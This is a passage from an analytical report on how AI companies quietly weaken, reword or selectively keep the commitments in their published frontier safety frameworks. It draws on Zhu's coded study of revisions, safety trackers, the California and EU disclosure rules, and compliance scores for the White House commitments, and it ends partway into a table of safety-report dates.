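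Finally, the record needs a log of what the company did at each model release: which version of the policy was in force, which tests it ran, what it published and when, and any exception it made. Without this log, an observer who reads only the policy can miss both broken promises and added precautions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and test results, although its policy still promised to share evaluation results. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. When Anthropic updated its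 policy page two days later, the newest version of the policy there was still the one from July (Anthropic, 2026).

### Following one commitment across versions

Tracking each commitment separately works better than comparing whole documents, because a framework mixes promises with definitions, background and descriptions of past work. Even one sentence, such as "We will test each model for biological and cyber risks, have outside experts review the results, and publish a summary," can contain at least three commitments. If the company later drops the outside experts, one of those commitments is gone, even though the sentence looks much the same.

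Zhu counts a statement as a commitment if its subject is the company or one of its named officers and it promises a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A present-tense description such as "we test every model" counts as a strong commitment. Zhu then looks in the following version for the passage that covers the same matter, even if the company has moved or renumbered it, and classes each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document, or newly added. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, threshold, responsible actor, strength of obligation, disclosure or consequence.

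Some of the rules are debatable. If a company drops an item from a list that begins with "including", Zhu treats the change as material, but not if the list begins with "for example". A commitment that becomes stronger in one respect and weaker in another counts as weakened, which tilts the totals slightly towards weakening. The results also depend on the unit, because the silent share fell from about two-thirds to about half when Zhu counted changed sections rather than changed commitments.

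Anthropic's schedule for testing its models shows how to trace a promise over time. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company reviewed its own compliance and found that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, a result still listed on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic said that the extra days had produced better tests, and the second version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Version 2.2, from May 2025, required a full assessment once a model had undergone either a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

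Version 3.0, of February 2026, drops both marks. A reader who searches only for the old sentence would record a removal, but Anthropic now says it will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, so a reader who looks for what does the same job would record a weakening. Zhu first coded the change as a removal, then as a weakening in the final coding. Anthropic announced the new schedule but did not mention that it had dropped the compute trigger.

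Zhu used one of Anthropic's Claude models to help trace 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions, then had two other Claude models independently classify a sample of fifty. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement with the original coding was at least 0.92 on whether a change was material and which way it went, but only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced it. No second person coded anything, and all the models came from Anthropic, whose own policy was in the sample. The findings on the direction of changes are therefore more reliable than those on whether changes were announced, but independent human readers still need to check them.

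### The choice of baseline

Whether conduct counts as a breach or full compliance can depend on which version of a policy an observer uses as the baseline. An evaluation that Anthropic completed five months after the previous one would have been two months late under the first version of its policy and on time under the second.

Companies sometimes dispute which version of a promise should be the baseline. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to release a model at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) until it had defined ASL-4. In May 2025 it treated Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having publicly defined ASL-4, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. That is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke the policy in force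 in 2025, but it doesn't address the charge that the company had withdrawn a promise. The main version history on Anthropic's website did not flag the withdrawal.

xAI's case is less clear, because the older text was a draft. It contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. Anyone who starts with the final version sees no threshold and so nothing for the model to have crossed. xAI could reply that a draft binds nobody, which is reasonable, but the sequence still belongs in the record.

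Auditors are especially likely to start the record too late. In January 2027, the accord's external auditors are likely to open the policy then in force. Zhu argues that an auditor who works only from the current text accepts every earlier unannounced change as part of the baseline.

Observers need different baselines to answer different questions. To decide whether a company broke its promise, they should use the version in force at the time. To judge a revision, they need the version just before it. To detect erosion, they need a fixed early version, such as the company's first framework or the text in force when it signed the Seoul commitments, because each small revision can look harmless when compared only with the one before. Observers should always state which baseline they used to reach a verdict.

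Judging a company against an early baseline can also be unfair. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval because it said rushed tests are worse, and it may well be right. A company that promised a lot in 2023 also has more promises it could weaken than one that promised almost nothing. Observers therefore need to know how strong a company's commitments are now, as well as whether they have weakened.

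### What the existing trackers can show

Several organisations monitor these promises, but none keeps the full record. The Midas Project, a non-profit, comes closest to continuous monitoring of the text. Its AI Policy Watchtower logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. Zhu criticises it for not measuring how much has changed or testing whether different readers would classify an edit the same way. METR's survey compares which elements appear in the companies' frameworks. It helps show how common a type of promise is, but a company can weaken its conditions for halting deployment and still be counted as having them.

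Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI measure the strength of frameworks in much more detail. They took 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. For each criterion, a framework gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, depending on how fully it addresses a checklist. Firm wording scores higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything for consistency. Each group counts for a quarter of the overall score.

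The results ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so these low scores are not evidence of decline. The scores are also based only on documents, so a company gets credit for a threshold set too high to catch anything and for a promise it doesn't keep. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

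An average score can hide a weakened commitment. If a company lost 20 points on risk treatment by deleting its conditions for halting development, it could gain 20 on governance by creating a board committee, and its overall score would stay the same. Scores for individual criteria are more informative. For example, Google DeepMind's score for internal advice and challenge fell after it replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues could make this comparison because Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the assessment. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, so the 34% score predates version 3.0, which removed the company's unilateral pause commitments.

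The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers frameworks as well as other areas, such as safety research and model cards, and its July 2026 edition also reported on pause commitments. The edition that Stelling and colleagues describe had 33 indicators in six domains. It rated Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead, at 21% to 20%. Both rankings could be right, since Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on some points and the index gives credit for other work.

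| Tracker | Best evidence it offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Midas Project's Watchtower | That a company edited a policy, even without announcing it | No measure of how much changed |
| METR's survey | How many companies have a given type of promise | Weakening that leaves the promise in place |
| Stelling and colleagues | How complete and firm a framework is | Conduct, and most earlier versions |
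| Future of Life Institute's index | How companies compare on a broad range of practices | Hard to trace a grade to one commitment |
| Zhu | Which commitments changed, and in which direction | Conduct |

Grades from successive editions of an index show a trend only if the indicators, companies and reviewers stay the same. SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, considered every public document a company had produced, including research papers, while the next one considered only frameworks. A company whose good practices appeared mainly in its papers could have lost points between the two without changing anything.

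Adding or dropping companies also moves the averages. If Stelling and colleagues had left out their three lowest scorers, the median would have been 20% instead of 18%. Reviewers' judgments also affect the results, even when the texts are the same. Zhu re-examined 249 commitments after his repeat codings disagreed, and for 125 of them he changed his classification of whether the company had announced the change. The remedy is to score the old documents again with the new criteria and reviewers, and to compare only companies that appear in both editions.

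### Anthropic's own archive

Anthropic keeps the fullest public record of any developer in Zhu's study. Its policy page lists all nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, with redlines for five of the eight revisions. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* also has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, which helps readers connect the assessment to the rules it was made under.

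Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. When it completes or substantially changes a goal, it moves the old wording to an archive, *Previous goals* (2026), and gives the reason. Some entries record straightforward successes. For example, Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method that was at least as good as its public bounty programme at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. It finished in October 2026 and reported that the automated system had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons.

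Other entries are more useful for spotting drift. One of Anthropic's goals was to update the published version of Claude's Constitution, the document on how its models should behave, within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July 2026 Anthropic changed this to 90 days from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. It called the change a clarification, but the 90-day period now starts later. The same goal included regular checks of training data against the constitution. Anthropic ran them, found nothing that its other reviews had missed, and stopped doing them routinely. On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, it retired the whole goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective, but kept the 90-day promise. It also admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended. This may be a sensible reallocation of effort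 or the start of a retreat, and the goals that replace it will be better evidence of which than Anthropic's explanation. Outsiders can debate the change because Anthropic kept the earlier wording.

The archive has gaps. Anthropic published no redline for version 3.0, which it described as a comprehensive rewrite. It has withdrawn three earlier versions of a companion document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so readers can't check the published changelog. Anthropic (2026) states that the public roadmap is redacted and that only staff, the board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside oversight body, receive the full text. The company also judges for itself whether it has met a goal. It wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of a project to simulate extreme security, although it had not focused on the physical security controls the project was meant to include.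 An outside record-keeper would have to mark the project as partly done.

### Legal duties to explain a revision

Two sets of rules now require companies to account for their revisions. One is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework, a term the act doesn't define, must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. Stelling and colleagues write that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. Since the fine depends on the company's own text, a company that expects to miss a commitment has a reason to rewrite it first.

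In the European Union, developers can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must assess their framework at least every twelve months. Each update needs a changelog stating how and why the framework changed, and signatories must send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The Californian rule requires only the reasons for a change, so the code requires more detail, but it requires signatories to send updates to a regulator rather than the public.

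Companies can also weaken voluntary promises to match legal minimums. Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, describing the change in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

That entry also shows what Zhu thinks is missing from both sets of rules. It mentions the schedule and gives a reason, but it does not make clear that reviews had become less frequent. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change to a commitment and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Microsoft's entry would then state that the interval between reviews had gone from six months to twelve and that this weakened the commitment. A long explanation does not replace such a list, since Anthropic's account of version 3.0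 ran to more than 14,000 words but had only three separate items for a revision with 86 material changes.

The proposal would take little work, since the people who revise a policy have both versions in front of them. It is harder to settle who decides which changes are material and whether each one tightens or loosens the policy. A company could describe a looser threshold as better calibrated, much as Anthropic called its later deadline a clarification. Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy the duty automatically, but this fits poorly with the requirement to state each change's direction. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, the markup showed all five material changes, but Anthropic did not state the direction of two of them. A regulator would do better to require both a redline, so that changes are hard to hide, and a list, so that they are easy to find. The AI Office already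 receives each update, so it could compare the versions itself without waiting for a new rule.

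## Quiet redefinition of the text

A company can weaken a commitment while keeping it in its framework under the same heading, often by changing only a word or a number. Comparing successive versions reveals these edits but doesn't settle what they mean, because companies also reword commitments for good reasons.

### How a promise can shrink

The easiest way to weaken a written commitment is to change its verb. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that a model's safety case, the structured argument that it is safe enough, "will be updated" through red-teaming and revised threat models. In version 3.0, from September 2025, it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues compared these passages and found similar edits at xAI. In its draft of February 2025, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards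 and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some cases. In August it wrote "we may notify", and said only that outside teams might see unredacted versions of its publications. xAI could drop all of these February commitments without breaching the August text.

A revision can also remove numbers from a threshold. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerns models that speed up AI research. Version 2.0 described progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", while version 3.0 has only "historical rates". Without the dates, the company can choose its own period for comparison, and if it includes recent years of fast progress, the same model may fall short of the threshold. The old threshold also covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, but the new one covers only a model that "has been used" for this, so the company may learn that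 a model meets the threshold only after the acceleration has happened. Zhu notes that Google DeepMind nevertheless told readers it had "sharpened" its definitions.

xAI dropped a number in June 2026. Its framework had required a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK, and the new version has general criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The old bar was very low, since a model could be dishonest almost half the time and still pass. The loss is mainly that outsiders could check the old criterion and can't check the new one.

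When a company shortens a list in its safety framework, it usually also removes a commitment. Google DeepMind's framework used to name the evidence the company would use to monitor a model after release, including incidents of misuse, continued testing and updated threat models. Version 3.0 refers only to "post-market monitoring". The company may still collect all of that evidence, but it could now stop collecting some of it without breaking the framework.

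Companies also move commitments into other documents. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described plans for independent validation of its risk assessments, a sample-based audit of its security controls, and tests by well-known outside experts. Version 3.0 contains none of these. The closest passage, in Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, says only in general terms that the company regularly tests its controls and has them independently reviewed. According to Zhu, Anthropic did not connect the two documents when it explained the revision. The commitment lost most of its detail in the move, although moving a commitment need not weaken it, and a document written to satisfy a law may well bind the company more tightly.

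When a company spreads its promises over two documents, the documents may also define the same term differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU's AI Act, overlaps with the company's older Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI warns that the older one may define catastrophic risk differently. A promise about catastrophic risk could therefore cover different dangers depending on which document it is in.

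Replacing a file without changing its version label is the hardest kind of change to notice, but it is rarely important. Among the nine replaced files described earlier, Zhu found only two material edits, both in Meta's framework. One was the narrower scope already mentioned. The other changed the condition for withholding a model to refer to "a threat scenario" instead of "a catastrophic outcome".

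A rewording that makes a promise clearer can also change what a company owes. In April 2026 Anthropic made what it called "two minor updates" to its policy. Readers had pointed out that its threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress could refer to progress in AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. Anthropic said that it meant capabilities and always had, which may be true. The capabilities threshold is probably harder to reach, because capabilities also depend on computing power, so doubling researchers' productivity might not double progress. Anyone who had read the promise the other way now has a weaker one. Zhu traced 61 commitments through the whole revision and found that four had become weaker, one was new and the rest were materially unchanged.

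### Endorsing a norm while lowering its demands

A company making these edits still endorses the norm, unlike one that attacks it openly. In *The hidden contestation of norms*, Drubel and Mende call this hidden discursive contestation, which is the hidden verbal challenge in the earlier table. It can undermine a norm's meaning, reasons or aims.

Drubel and Mende's example is the norm of decent work, which covers rights at work, employment, social protection and dialogue between workers and employers. It is part of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and hardly anyone opposes it openly. Yet in 2019 more than 630 million workers lived on less than $3.20 a day. To see whether the way people talked about the norm helped explain this gap, Drubel and Mende examined debates in the International Labour Organization (ILO) committee that questions governments about breaches of labour conventions,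 and in a UN working group drafting a binding treaty on business and human rights. They coded each reference to decent work over several readings of the records and identified four forms of hidden contestation.

**Deflecting responsibility.** Everyone accepted the norm of decent work, but no one in particular had to fulfil it. Governments and employers each said the other was responsible, and both blamed criminals, informal markets or workers' lack of skills.

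The closest AI parallel is a clause, described in GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, that lets a company lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025, writing that it "may adjust our requirements" in that situation. The reasoning is that one more unsafe model adds little risk once a similar one is available. But if one company lowers its safeguards, the next can point to two companies with weaker safeguards, and each can truthfully say that it added little risk. GovAI still considers it generally sensible to measure how much risk a model adds. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic, in version 2.2 of its policy, paired its own clause with a promise to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The parallel is also imperfect because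 OpenAI listed the clause in its change log, though the clause's effect on who is responsible was less obvious.

**Forestalling stronger measures** means praising a norm in order to argue that nothing more is needed. In the treaty talks, the International Organisation of Employers responded to proposals for regulating supply chains by saying that global trade already creates decent jobs. The company documents discussed here contain no clear AI example. The nearest is an update that OpenAI (2025) issued before the Paris AI summit, affirming that it remained committed to its earlier voluntary promises, but OpenAI was not using those promises to resist a proposal. For Drubel and Mende, endorsing an unfulfilled norm counts as contestation only when a concrete measure is under discussion and the speaker uses the endorsement to avoid it.

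**People can redefine a norm by treating it as a means to something else.** ILO delegates often defended labour standards on the ground that they help the economy grow. If that is the reason for having the standards, a government can cut them whenever they seem to cost more than they bring in. Paraguay's representative even argued against child labour partly because it threatened the future productivity of adults. The evidence that this happens with AI commitments is weak. When Microsoft halved the frequency of its framework reviews, it cited regulatory obligations, although the purpose of the reviews was to improve the framework. If legal compliance becomes the only reason for a review, any review the law doesn't require is hard to defend. But Microsoft gave this explanation in one line of a change log, which isn't enough to show that it sees compliance as the only reason for its reviews.

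**Promoting one part of a norm at the expense of another.** Governments and employers emphasised creating jobs, one part of decent work, and treated labour standards as something that would follow later. The best AI example of any of the four forms is OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" and stronger requirements for reducing them. In the same revision, according to Fortune, OpenAI made testing for a model's ability to spread disinformation voluntary instead of mandatory. The firm kept its commitment to testing for severe harm but narrowed the range of harms it had to test for. It may have been right, since persuasive ability isn't necessarily dangerous and a company's testing staff have limited time. Even so, readers could not have learned from the words "sharper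 focus" alone which risk no longer required testing.

Interpretation of this kind can show how a phrase works in context, but not how often companies loosen a promise without saying so, which requires counting cases.

### How Zhu counts silent changes

Zhu asks what a reader would learn about a revision from the company's account alone. Seven of the twelve developers in the study had published at least two versions of their frameworks, which gave nineteen pairs of consecutive versions, and Zhu traced twelve of them. Most of the others were Anthropic revisions with a published redline, which discloses every edit.

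The coding had several steps:

1. A Claude model compared the two versions of each framework using a written codebook. It produced 710 rows, one per commitment, each with the wording from both versions and a reason for the classification. A commitment that went through several revisions has several rows.
2. Zhu checked 244 rows individually, including all the low-confidence material changes and those affected by later clarifications to the codebook. He sampled 45 of the rest and changed one.
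3. The model repeated the whole task three times without seeing the earlier answers. Wherever a repeat disagreed with Zhu's classification, he re-examined the row, which meant 249 rows in all.
4. New instances of the model coded those 249 rows blind. They disagreed with Zhu on 92, and he changed 37.
5. Two other Claude models coded the sample of fifty already mentioned.

The codebook classes a material change as announced if someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. The change is partly announced if the account identifies the commitment, or a recognisable group of commitments, but not what happened to it. It is silent if the account doesn't point to the commitment at all. For example, Meta wrote in its change log that the measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so Zhu counts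 that weakening as announced. Google DeepMind's missing "2x" is partly announced, because the company mentioned sharpened definitions.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. It has two versions, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a partial announcement is good enough:

- Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
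- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's April 2025 revision, for example, contained 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. The strict rate counts the partly announced changes as unannounced, which gives 24 ÷ 42, or 57%. The lenient rate counts only the 10 that were not announced at all, which gives 10 ÷ 42, or 24%. The rates differ by the 14 partly announced changes, a third of the total, for which a reader would know roughly where to look but not what to expect.

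OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models, but the new version has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. OpenAI also added a footnote under which models fine-tuned or compressed from one below the "High" danger threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. Neither change is among the twelve items in the change log.

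The direction of the changes is more striking than their rate. Thirty of the 42 changes weakened or removed a commitment, two strengthened one and ten added a new one, even though OpenAI's announcement stressed stronger requirements. The announcement can still be accurate, because Zhu gives every commitment equal weight and one strict new requirement can matter more than several small losses. But someone who relied on the announcement would not have expected so many commitments to be weakened or removed. Well before the study, the blogger thezvi told readers in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* not to rely on the change log because it was incomplete.

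### What the twelve revisions show

The table gives the results for each pair. "Weaker" includes commitments that the company removed or moved to another document. xAI has no rates because it published no account of any of its revisions.

| Revision | Weaker | Stronger | New | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
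| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, between two February 2025 drafts | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | – | – |
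| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | – | – |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | – | – |

Across the eight revisions for which the company gave an account of its changes, 252 of 392 material changes (64%) were silent or only partly announced. This is the strict rate. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, was 30%, or 118 changes. Both rates exclude xAI because it gave no account of its changes, and this makes the industry look more open. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would be about 71% and the lenient rate 43%.

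A longer account did not help much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was by far the longest, but it never mentioned that the company had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The number of separate items in an account was a better guide to the strict rate than its length. Accounts with more items tended to have a lower rate, and Microsoft, which listed six items for 21 material changes, had the highest. This pattern is worth checking, but eight revisions are too few to call it a finding. The difference between narrative accounts (70% strict) and itemised ones (61%) could also easily be chance.

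Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% made them weaker. The figure stays between 67% and 78% whichever company is left out. It counts commitments that became both stronger and weaker as weaker, but excluding those cases still gives 70%.

The 75% covers only existing commitments, and shows that when companies materially revised one, they usually weakened it. It leaves out 173 new commitments, so it does not show that frameworks as a whole got weaker. New and strengthened commitments together slightly outnumber the weakened ones, though Meta's revision accounts for a third of the additions, and some of them may be weak, since the codebook counts even statements that use "may" or "could". The 75% is still more relevant to erosion than the overall balance, because a new commitment on one subject can't show that an old one on another still holds. Some revisions do strengthen existing commitments.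 Google DeepMind's revision of April 2026 strengthened more commitments than it weakened, seven months after one that had done the opposite.

### Why weakenings are quieter

By the strict standard, 70% of the weakenings were silent, against 52% of the strengthenings. Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations.

The first is structural secrecy, a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. In a large organisation, each specialised team sees only its own part of the work, and nobody sees how the small departures add up. In an AI company, a security team might edit the security chapter and a testing team the thresholds, while someone else writes the change log from memory of the revision's purpose. That person would omit many changes without meaning to hide any. This fits the partly announced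 changes well, because companies tended to describe a revision by theme and miss the individual commitments. But it doesn't explain why weakenings would go unannounced more often than strengthenings, since an inattentive writer should be equally likely to forget either.

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, and later Nils Brunsson, described decoupling, in which an organisation keeps the formal structure it shows to outsiders separate from what it actually does. Such an organisation would advertise the rules it adds and say less about those it relaxes. Zhu concludes that the difference between 70% and 52% fits decoupling. He does not infer intent, and points out that the people who write change logs may simply be proud of the new measures they introduced.

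The lenient standard weakens this conclusion. Under it, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, so companies pointed out both kinds of change about equally often. They were less likely to state the direction of the change when they weakened a commitment, fully announcing about 30% of weakenings and 48% of strengthenings. The evidence therefore shows companies using words like "adjusted", "refined" or "sharpened" when a commitment became weaker, but it does not show them concealing that the commitment changed.

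Companies were most open about some of their largest retreats. Meta said it had given up "Do not release", and Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments. A company that cared only about appearances would presumably have been quietest about these changes. The most likely explanation may be a combination of the two, in which companies announce the changes they expect people to notice and describe the rest in vague terms that happen to favour them. Zhu's data aren't enough to test this, because nobody has rated how important each change was.

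The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. By Zhu's test, a gap as large as the one between 70% and 52% would arise about 2% of the time if direction made no difference. But the test treats each change as independent, and changes in the same revision are not, because one person may have written the whole account. Zhu raises the same objection when he compares the different forms of account. Looking at each revision separately avoids part of the problem, and in seven of the eight, a larger share of weakenings than of strengthenings was silent. But several of these seven had very few strengthenings. Anthropic's version 3.0 had four, and if the company had fully announced one fewer of them, strengthenings would have had the larger silent share in that revision.

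### How far the figures can be trusted

Zhu, the only human coder, also wrote the codebook, settled the disagreements and held the hypothesis, so the agreement between models mainly shows that they can apply his rules consistently. The classification of direction still looks solid, because the two outside models put the share of weakenings in the fifty-row sample at 77% and 78%, compared with 85% under Zhu's codes.

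The codes for whether a company announced a change are less certain. The outside models' agreement on these was about 0.6, below the 0.667 that Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in content analysis, requires even for tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced, and the gap between weakenings and strengthenings depends on that distinction. Zhu's own re-examination moved 80 changes from silent to partly announced. With the later corrections, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Anyone citing the study should say which rate they mean and treat the lenient one as provisional. Zhu has released the material that independent coders would need to check it.

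The study also has no rates from other industries for comparison. If banks or airlines revised their published policies in the same way and announced even fewer of the changes, 64% would be unremarkable. The study therefore can't show that AI companies are unusually evasive. It can't yet show whether legal duties help, either. The strict rate was 67% for the five revisions after California's law took effect and 60% for the three before it, but there are too few revisions to attribute the difference to anything.

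Finally, a framework may not match what the company does. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer might strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying the public text, or do the reverse. Google DeepMind may still use the "2x" figure internally. OpenAI's practice seems to have become stricter than its text in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company had put its largest planned training run on hold and was adding stronger safeguards and monitoring while it was still rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Someone who read only the framework would have underestimated OpenAI's caution at the time. But a company can easily withdraw precautions that exist only in practice, and outsiders will be able to hold OpenAI to the stricter safeguards only if the new version makes them obligations.

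## Selective compliance and repeated exceptions

A company can also fall short of a written commitment without changing the text. This happens in three ways, which look alike at first because each begins with the company failing to keep a promise.

A company may break a promise once, for example by publishing one safety report late and the next four on time. Another pattern is to consistently keep some promises and neglect others. The company might publish its reports on time while outsiders find no sign of the programme it promised to stop employees stealing model weights. A company may also keep making exceptions to the same promise. It might exempt one model as a preview, the next as a minor update and a third because it is only for business customers, so that after two years the promise has applied to hardly any release.

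Selective compliance is a sign of erosion if the company used to keep the demanding promises and now keeps only the easy or visible ones. If it has neglected the same promises since the day it signed, they never affected its conduct, so its commitment to them has not weakened. Recurring exceptions are inherently closer to erosion, though each may be sound on its own. It helps to ask whether the reason for an exception would also cover the next release. A test server failure would not, but calling the model a preview would, for as long as the company chooses to call its models previews. Whether a run of lapses is too long to be bad luck is a separate, statistical question.

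### Letter and purpose

The political scientist Zoltán Búzás studies governments that comply with the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, which he calls evasion. In one of his cases, the French government cleared Roma camps in the summer of 2010 and sent thousands of people to Romania and Bulgaria. European law forbids ethnic discrimination and requires officials to judge each expulsion individually. After the press obtained a ministry circular telling officials to give priority to Roma camps, the government replaced it with one about illegal camps in general and continued the expulsions. Many of those who left also accepted a small payment, which made their departure formally voluntary.

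Evasion is harder to challenge than an open violation, because a government or AI company can point to the text of its commitment, while its critics have to argue about what the text was for. For example, a company that has promised to test a model before release could test an early version, without the tools that customers will later connect to it, and truthfully report that it had tested the model.

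Sometimes a commitment is worded so narrowly that it is easy to evade. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) points out that the July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any released at the time. A company slightly behind the leader could therefore release one model after another without the commitments applying to any of them. For the companies that signed that September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

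Búzás's concept includes intent, which outsiders can seldom establish. But they can determine whether a company's conduct served the purpose of its promise, provided they wrote down that purpose before looking at the conduct. Otherwise a critic can always find some purpose that the company failed to serve.

### One round of scores

Wang and colleagues' study is the most systematic check of whether companies kept their commitments to the White House. It covers all sixteen signatories: the original seven, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The eight commitments concern red-teaming, information sharing, the security of model weights, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, watermarking, public reporting, research on societal risks, and work on society's greatest challenges.

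The commitments include no criteria for judging whether a company has kept them, so Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text. The commitment on weight security, for example, became three indicators, covering cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. For each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, they looked for evidence the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. They searched partly with an AI tool and checked its results by hand. A company scored 1 on an indicator if they found sufficient documentation and 0 if not.

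The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%). The six top scorers, all with at least 60%, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon). Early signatories also tended to score higher than late ones.

Weight security had clearly the lowest average score, at 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it, including Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Cohere. If the three indicators count equally, the sixteen companies earned about 8 of 48 possible points, all of which went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Even these five documented only about half of what they had promised.

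The scores show selective disclosure. One possible explanation is selective compliance, in which companies publish reports but neglect security because reports are visible and security is expensive, but the scores don't establish this. Public reporting is the only one of the eight commitments that obliges a company to publish anything, so a zero there is close to a breach. A zero on weight security may mean that the company has no insider-threat programme, or that it has one and sees no reason to describe it to potential thieves. Wang and colleagues add that the security commitment fits some signatories badly, because they largely do not develop their own models.

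These scores can't show erosion, because there is only one round of them. A score of 50% at the end of 2024 could be a fall from 80% or a rise from 20%. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish what they have done for each commitment, for example six months after signing. If the White House had required this in 2023, observers would have had an earlier round to compare with.

Even a second round with the same indicators would miss some kinds of decline. A company that replaced a hundred-page safety report with two pages could score 1 both times, as long as the two pages mentioned each required subject. The rubric also doesn't show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same without it.

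### Safety reports at launch

Tracking a single promise over time avoids some of these problems. The promise to publish a safety report at launch is a good choice because it applies to every major model, and anyone can look up the launch and report dates. The series below takes its dates from the companies' own announcements and reports. It begins with three disputed releases from 2025, followed by the same companies' next flagship models and three releases from early 2026.

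| Model | Launch | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025, as "experimental" | About three weeks later |
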